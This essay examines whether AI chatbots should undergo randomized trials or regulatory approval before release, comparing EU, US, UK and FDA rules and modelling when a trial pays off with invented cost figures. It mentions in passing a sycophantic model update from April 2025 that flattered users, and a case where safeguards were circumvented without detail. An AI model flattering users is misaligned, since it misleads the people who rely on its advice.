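On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and use for good. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published his exchange with Burnham in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham suggested that independent experts could work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published. Any rule on trials would need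 to settle who can publish the results, because verification is of little use to the public if the company controls what people can read.

The Observer also reported in November that some parliamentarians wanted chatbots to be tested like medicines or air fryers, which are tested in very different ways.

A company can't normally sell a new medicine in the UK without a licence from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which can refuse to grant one. The company has to submit evidence of the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. This usually includes randomized trials, although regulators sometimes accept other evidence for rare or very serious diseases. The agency's standard national assessment takes up to 150 days, not counting pauses for the company to answer questions. That is three times the usual gap between OpenAI's frontier releases, and it doesn't include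 the time needed for the trials.

A manufacturer can sell an air fryer without a licence if it checks that the product meets safety requirements, keeps technical records, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the required mark. Authorities can investigate later and order a recall. Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards, which test for hazards such as overheating and electric shock without a trial with people. A similar system for chatbots would lead to trials only if a standard called for them. A standard for emotional dependence would be much harder to write than one for hot surfaces, because there is no agreed test for how much dependence is too much.

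The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already resemble the air fryer model, in that many developers can assess their own compliance, sign a declaration and begin selling. A call for product testing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a government agency will look at the evidence before release.

### How the rules compare

The table gives each rule's or proposal's answers to the four questions. "Not specified" means that its main provisions leave the method open.

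| Rule or proposal | Status | Evidence from people? | Random assignment? | Before release? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Optional | Not required | Yes, under the Code | Developer, usually outside evaluators, then the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | In force | Allowed | Not required | Yes, if the developer chooses to test | National authority approves the plan |
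| California, SB 53 | In force | Not specified | Not required | Summary due by release | Developer; the state can enforce disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Not specified | Not required | Summary due by release | Developer; the state can enforce disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not specified | Not specified | No binding safety standard | New federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, approval needed | New federal regulator |
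| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not specified | Not specified | Government could block release | New federal regulator, with evaluators inside companies |
| FDA rule on behavioural therapy software | In force | Yes | Not required, but companies have used it | Yes | FDA |
| FDA change control plans | In force | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Before each update | FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer applies it |
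| UK AI Security Institute testing | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Sometimes | Institute advises but can't stop a release |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Recommendations to government | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Independent verification |
| Testing chatbots like medicines | Suggested | Yes | Usually | Yes | Regulator grants a licence |
| Testing chatbots like air fryers | Suggested | Only if a standard requires it | Only if a standard requires it | Yes | Manufacturer makes a declaration |

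Of the rules in force, only the FDA's rule on therapy software clearly requires evidence from people, and whether it applies depends on what the maker claims the product does. The rules for frontier models apply regardless of the developer's claims, but they focus on catastrophic risks and largely let developers choose their methods. Neither kind of rule requires a trial of how a new general-purpose assistant affects the people who use it every day.

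Amending one of these laws to require a randomized trial would not be enough to fill that gap, because a developer could comply by running a trial too small to detect a modest decline and reporting no significant difference. A useful rule would have to state which outcomes to measure, what to compare the model with, how long to follow people, and how large a loss the trial must be able to rule out.

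## The case for and against requiring a trial before release

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, proposed that companies should have to convince a regulator that an AI product is safe before they release it, as drug companies must convince the FDA. Hinton said on a podcast that drug companies do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the agency, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to a Chinese report of the interview, IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The White House had considered something similar in May, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised fears about cyberattacks. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) observe in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that Mythos led even some opponents of heavy regulation to think about approval before release.

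Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test data to decide whether a company can go ahead. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to the regulator's standards. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack a comparable incentive, because a rich company can treat fines as an ordinary expense.

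The argument for requiring a randomized trial on this model needs five premises:

1. Some serious harms appear only when people use a model.
2. A trial can detect those harms in time.
3. The result applies to the product that the company actually sells.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the cost of delay.
5. No cheaper evidence would do.

All five have to hold for a particular release, and they hold for some releases much better than for others.

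### Harms that depend on users

The Oxford medical trial supports the first premise, since the models usually named a relevant condition on their own but people using them usually didn't. But some of the gravest dangers don't involve ordinary users. In a newsletter reposted by Encode, an AI advocacy group, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that many of the most concerning risks come from how developers use models internally. Barriers to release wouldn't reduce those risks, and would lengthen the period when outside experts have no access to the model. Carpenter and Ezell add that an unapproved drug on a shelf is fairly harmless, while someone could steal an unreleased model.

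The premise still holds despite Toner's objection, because it only requires that some serious harms depend on users. But the objection does show that a trial requirement can't replace security rules or checks on internal use. A regulator would also have to give independent researchers access during the trial to avoid the extra secrecy.

### Knowing what to look for

Carpenter and Ezell consider knowledge of likely harms one of the weakest parts of the comparison between drugs and AI. Many drugs strain the liver, so regulators have decades of data on how to measure liver damage and how often to expect it. Nobody has comparable data on the harms of frontier AI. Analysts also tend to assume that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake Carpenter and Ezell call the Lucretius problem, using Nassim Taleb's term. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests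 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes to fill this gap by systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios. These scenarios could suggest new outcomes to measure in a misuse trial, but they seem less likely to reveal subtle effects on everyday users.

Randomization partly addresses the problem of unforeseen harms, because researchers can detect a harm without predicting how it comes about. A trial that records broad outcomes, such as emergency visits, sick days and time spent with other people, can reveal an effect that nobody predicted if it is common enough. Some harms are also already familiar, including sycophancy, dependence and bad medical advice.

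Harms that develop slowly are harder to detect in time. Drug regulators often rely on *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour growth instead of survival. A chatbot trial might record after two weeks how often people ask the chatbot for advice they used to get from friends, instead of waiting a year to measure loneliness. Researchers would first have to show that the early measure predicts the later one. Carpenter and Ezell note that surrogates are still controversial in medicine.

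Trials can also underestimate a danger. METR notes in its essay that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. It also expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define. The second premise is therefore reasonable for common harms that appear within weeks, but doubtful for harms that are rare, slow or dependent on skilled attackers.

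### Whether the tested product is the one people get

Patients in a drug trial take the same molecule as patients who later buy it, so a regulator can combine the experience of thousands of people. AI products vary much more. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and their customers can change a model's risks by training it further or connecting it to other software. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that researchers tested, and that a hospital with a different workflow needs further reasons to rely on the model.

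*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes how the EU and the UK classify changes to approved medicines by risk. A company can adjust its manufacturing slightly and notify the regulator, but it needs approval for a major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A regulator could treat changes to AI models the same way.

Deciding which changes are major is difficult. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 kept the name GPT-4o, so it would probably have counted as minor. A regulator could define a major change by behaviour instead of version number. The developer would run the same few thousand test conversations on every version, and a large enough shift in flattery, refusals or medical advice would trigger a new trial. This would miss any change that doesn't show up in the test conversations.

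Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the FDA has asked separately about updates to underlying models supplied by other companies, because a supplier may trigger a change that the device maker didn't choose.

### What delay costs

Sceptics of approval are most persuasive on the fourth premise. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* begins with the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers cost thousands of lives each year. Officials get the blame when a drug they approved hurts someone, but rarely when people die waiting for one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. Delaying a capable AI model could likewise postpone better diagnoses,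 new medicines and defences against cyberattacks.

Those lost benefits should be counted, but the essay exaggerates the contrast when it compares 10–15 years for a drug with 10–15 months for an AI model. The first figure covers everything from discovery to registration, and most of that time isn't spent waiting for a regulator's decision. A patient may also have no good substitute for a delayed drug, while someone waiting for a new assistant can usually keep using the old one and misses only the improvement. If a developer works on its next model while a trial runs, eight-week trials make every model eight weeks late, but the delays don't add up. They could add up if the developer needs to learn from each release before building the next model.

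Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that foreign developers would keep publishing models that Americans could download. US companies would bear the costs, while determined attackers got similar capabilities elsewhere. Castro also warns that slow government reviews are poorly suited to AI, citing the five to nine years that safety reviews of new aircraft take. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that regulation always requires such sacrifices. It cites a report that eleven companies had approval under China's generative AI rules less than a month after they took effect. This is good evidence that a government can decide quickly, but those companies had completed filings, which take much less time than trials.

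Castro also worries about political interference, because officials who control releases could punish a company they dislike. That can also happen without an approval law. Sexton (2026), who supports mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, says the June 2026 order against Fable 5 came after another company found a way around its safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval but considers the current informal system worse than formal licensing in some ways, because officials don't have to publish their reasons or allow an appeal.

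Two further objections mainly concern how a government would write the rule. Large companies can survive a delay more easily than startups, so a trial requirement should probably cover only the most capable models and high-risk products, with public money for shared trials. In the United States, a model's output may count as speech, and the First Amendment strongly disfavours requiring permission before someone speaks. A rule about measured harms to users may be more likely to survive in court than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing, but the question is open.

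### Whether cheaper evidence would do

The FDA often accepts much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2025, and that fewer than 2% of cleared devices had support from randomized trials. An "FDA for AI" could therefore require very few trials. The low percentage doesn't show that the other evidence was adequate. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA has said that older methods for software with fixed outputs "may not be appropriate" for generative AI.

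How well a cheaper test can replace a trial depends on the harm. Testers can detect flattery by scoring conversations, but exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict the Oxford results. A regulator could reasonably accept a cheaper test for any outcome where the test had already predicted the results of several trials, and require a trial for all other outcomes.

Researchers may also be able to reuse data from old trials. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE that uses data from an earlier trial to help evaluate a new model. Data can be reused only for patients who would have had comparable clinical decisions and outcomes in the new trial. This condition is plausible for software that flags some patients for screening, because two versions will flag many of the same people. The method would save much less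 in a trial of a general assistant, because conversations with two different chatbots will rarely be the same.

### A rule for deciding when a trial pays

The premises can be combined into a simple rule. A trial before release is worthwhile if

chance of a serious defect × share of such defects the trial would catch × harm avoided > cost of delay

The harm and the cost have to be in the same units, such as millions of dollars. In an invented example, a major new version of an assistant has a 5% chance of a serious defect. The trial has a 75% chance of measuring the right outcome and, if it does, an 80% chance of detecting the defect. If the defect exists, the trial therefore has a 60% chance of detecting it (0.75 × 0.8). The defect would do 10 units of harm a month, and without a trial the developer would take ten months to find and fix it, so the total harm would be 100 units.

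expected benefit = 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3 units

The trial is worth running if the loss from a two-month delay is 2 units, but not if it is 4. The table applies the rule to other invented cases.

| Release | Chance of serious defect | Share caught | Harm avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major version of an assistant | 5% | 60% | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Minor update | 0.5% | 40% | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
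| Companion chatbot for teenagers | 10% | 60% | 200 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Model with published weights | 5% | 30% | 400 | 6 | 2 |

A trial of the minor update isn't worth the wait, because a defect is unlikely and would probably be small. The case for a trial of the companion chatbot is much stronger, because emotional attachment is part of the product, its users are young, and they lose relatively little if it arrives three months later.

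For the model with published weights, the harm is larger because people can keep using copies after the developer discovers the defect. The trial catches a smaller share because others can remove the safeguards or retrain the model in ways that nobody tested. Castro's point about foreign models matters a great deal here because people may already be able to download a similar model. If nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway through that model, the harm avoided falls from 400 units to 40 and the benefit falls to 0.6, which is too little to justify the trial.

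The rule leaves out false alarms and the trial's own cost. If 95% of models are sound, 2.5% of those fail the trial, and each false alarm causes a loss of 20 units, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.95 × 0.025 × 20, or about half a unit per model.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows the rule's inputs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that analysts can assign reliable probabilities to many AI risks. The rule can still show how likely a serious defect must be to justify a trial. In the first example, a delay that does 2 units of harm is justified only if that chance is above 2 / (0.60 × 100), or 3.3%. Sceptics and supporters can then debate whether the chance is that high, rather than whether AI resembles a drug.

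### When a developer can release first and test afterwards

A trial run after release may still provide part of the benefit. METR's essay accepts testing after release only if the developer can reverse the release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

In the invented example, if the two-month trial of the assistant starts on release day, a defect does 20 units of harm before the result arrives, and the trial prevents the other 80. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.60 × 80 = 2.4 units, without delaying the release. Waiting for the result would prevent only another 0.6 units of harm and lose 2 units through the delay, so the developer should release the assistant and run the trial at the same time.

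For the companion chatbot, by contrast, it is better to finish the trial before release. The chatbot does 20 units of harm a month, so a three-month trial that starts on release day prevents 140 units, compared with 200 if the trial is done first. The expected benefit falls from 12 units to 8.4. Waiting therefore gains 3.6 units and loses 1.5. Nobody can recall published weights, so for them almost all the benefit of a trial depends on running it before release.

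Expected harm can be low even when the risk of a disaster is intolerable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that causes 10,000 units of harm adds only 10 units to the expected harm, but a government may reasonably refuse to let a company take that chance with the public while a trial is running. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a closed model can go offline worldwide within days of its release, but it would not have undone an attack that someone had already carried out with the model's help.

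Reversibility also depends on having a remedy ready. METR's essay advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If the developer in the example needed three more months after the result to build a filter, the harm would last five months instead of two, and the trial's benefit would fall from 2.4 units to 1.5. Deploying a filter early also gives engineers time to reduce wrongful refusals, such as those of scientists' legitimate questions. The essay suggests deciding in advance which trial results would require the safeguards to work reliably.

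### Four policies

Suppose a developer releases seven major versions of its assistant and twenty minor updates in a year, with the same harms and costs as before. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Trials a year | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before every release | 27 | 23 | 24 | −1 |
| Trial before major releases only | 7 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
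| Two trials a year that also check benchmarks | 2 | About 10 | 0 | About 10 |
| Conditional release of major versions, with a trial under way | 7 | About 17 | 0 | About 17 |

Requiring a trial for every release is the simplest rule and the hardest to evade, since nobody has to decide which changes are major. It is also wasteful, because the twenty minor updates account for 10 units of delay and only 2 units of harm prevented. There would be far too few people to run twenty-seven trials a year. Developers might also respond by bundling small fixes into a few large releases, which would leave users with known faults for longer.

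Limiting trials to large changes and sensitive uses avoids most of that waste. A sensitive use should require a trial on its own because a company can turn an existing model into a companion for teenagers without changing the model. The policy's main weakness is that a harmful update can pass as minor, as happened in April 2025.

Periodic trials prevent more harm per trial than the other policies in this example, but only if they improve the benchmarks. About half of the 10 units comes from the two trials themselves. The other half assumes that better benchmarks catch a fifth of serious defects in the other five major versions before release, and it disappears if benchmark scores are unrelated to what happens to users. Periodic trials suit laboratory misuse studies best, provided the risk between trials stays tolerable.

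They could also be a step towards stricter rules. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from the market but not block them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and the science of trials improved. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, likewise recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply it.

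Conditional release has the highest net benefit here, but it relies on the developer finishing the trial and acting on the results. Drug companies have a poor record on studies they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Monitoring is weak as well. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a government audit in which the FDA acknowledged that its surveillance of products on the market was "inadequate".

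An AI regulator could have more leverage, because developers want permission for another major version every few weeks and the regulator could refuse the next release if the last trial was late. The permit would also have to require the developer to keep a randomly chosen control group on the older model until the trial ended. Since the next model will often be released before the trial's results are in, the regulator should apply an unfavourable finding to that model too, until the developer shows that it has removed the defect.

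### How a null result can mislead

Under any of these policies, a regulator might read a null result from a small trial as proof of safety. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model doubles novices' odds of success at a dangerous task, and that otherwise it makes no difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that a model is dangerous after a null result is

0.05 × (1 − power) / [0.05 × (1 − power) + 0.95 × 0.95]

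Active Site's trial had 36% power to detect an effect of that size. If the chance of danger was 5% before such a trial, a null result would lower it only to 3.4%. With 80% power, a null result would lower it to 1.1%.

Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in the newsletter that government approval would create "a false sense of security", because testers can learn only a limited amount about a general-purpose technology before release. That false sense of security could cancel the benefit of a trial. In the example of the assistant, the trial misses 40% of serious defects. If approval makes the developer less watchful, and it takes twenty months instead of ten to find a missed defect, the expected extra harm is 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2 units. The trial's benefit then falls from 3 units to 1, which is less than the loss from the delay. To avoid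 this, developers would have to monitor a model that passed its trial as closely as one that never had a trial.
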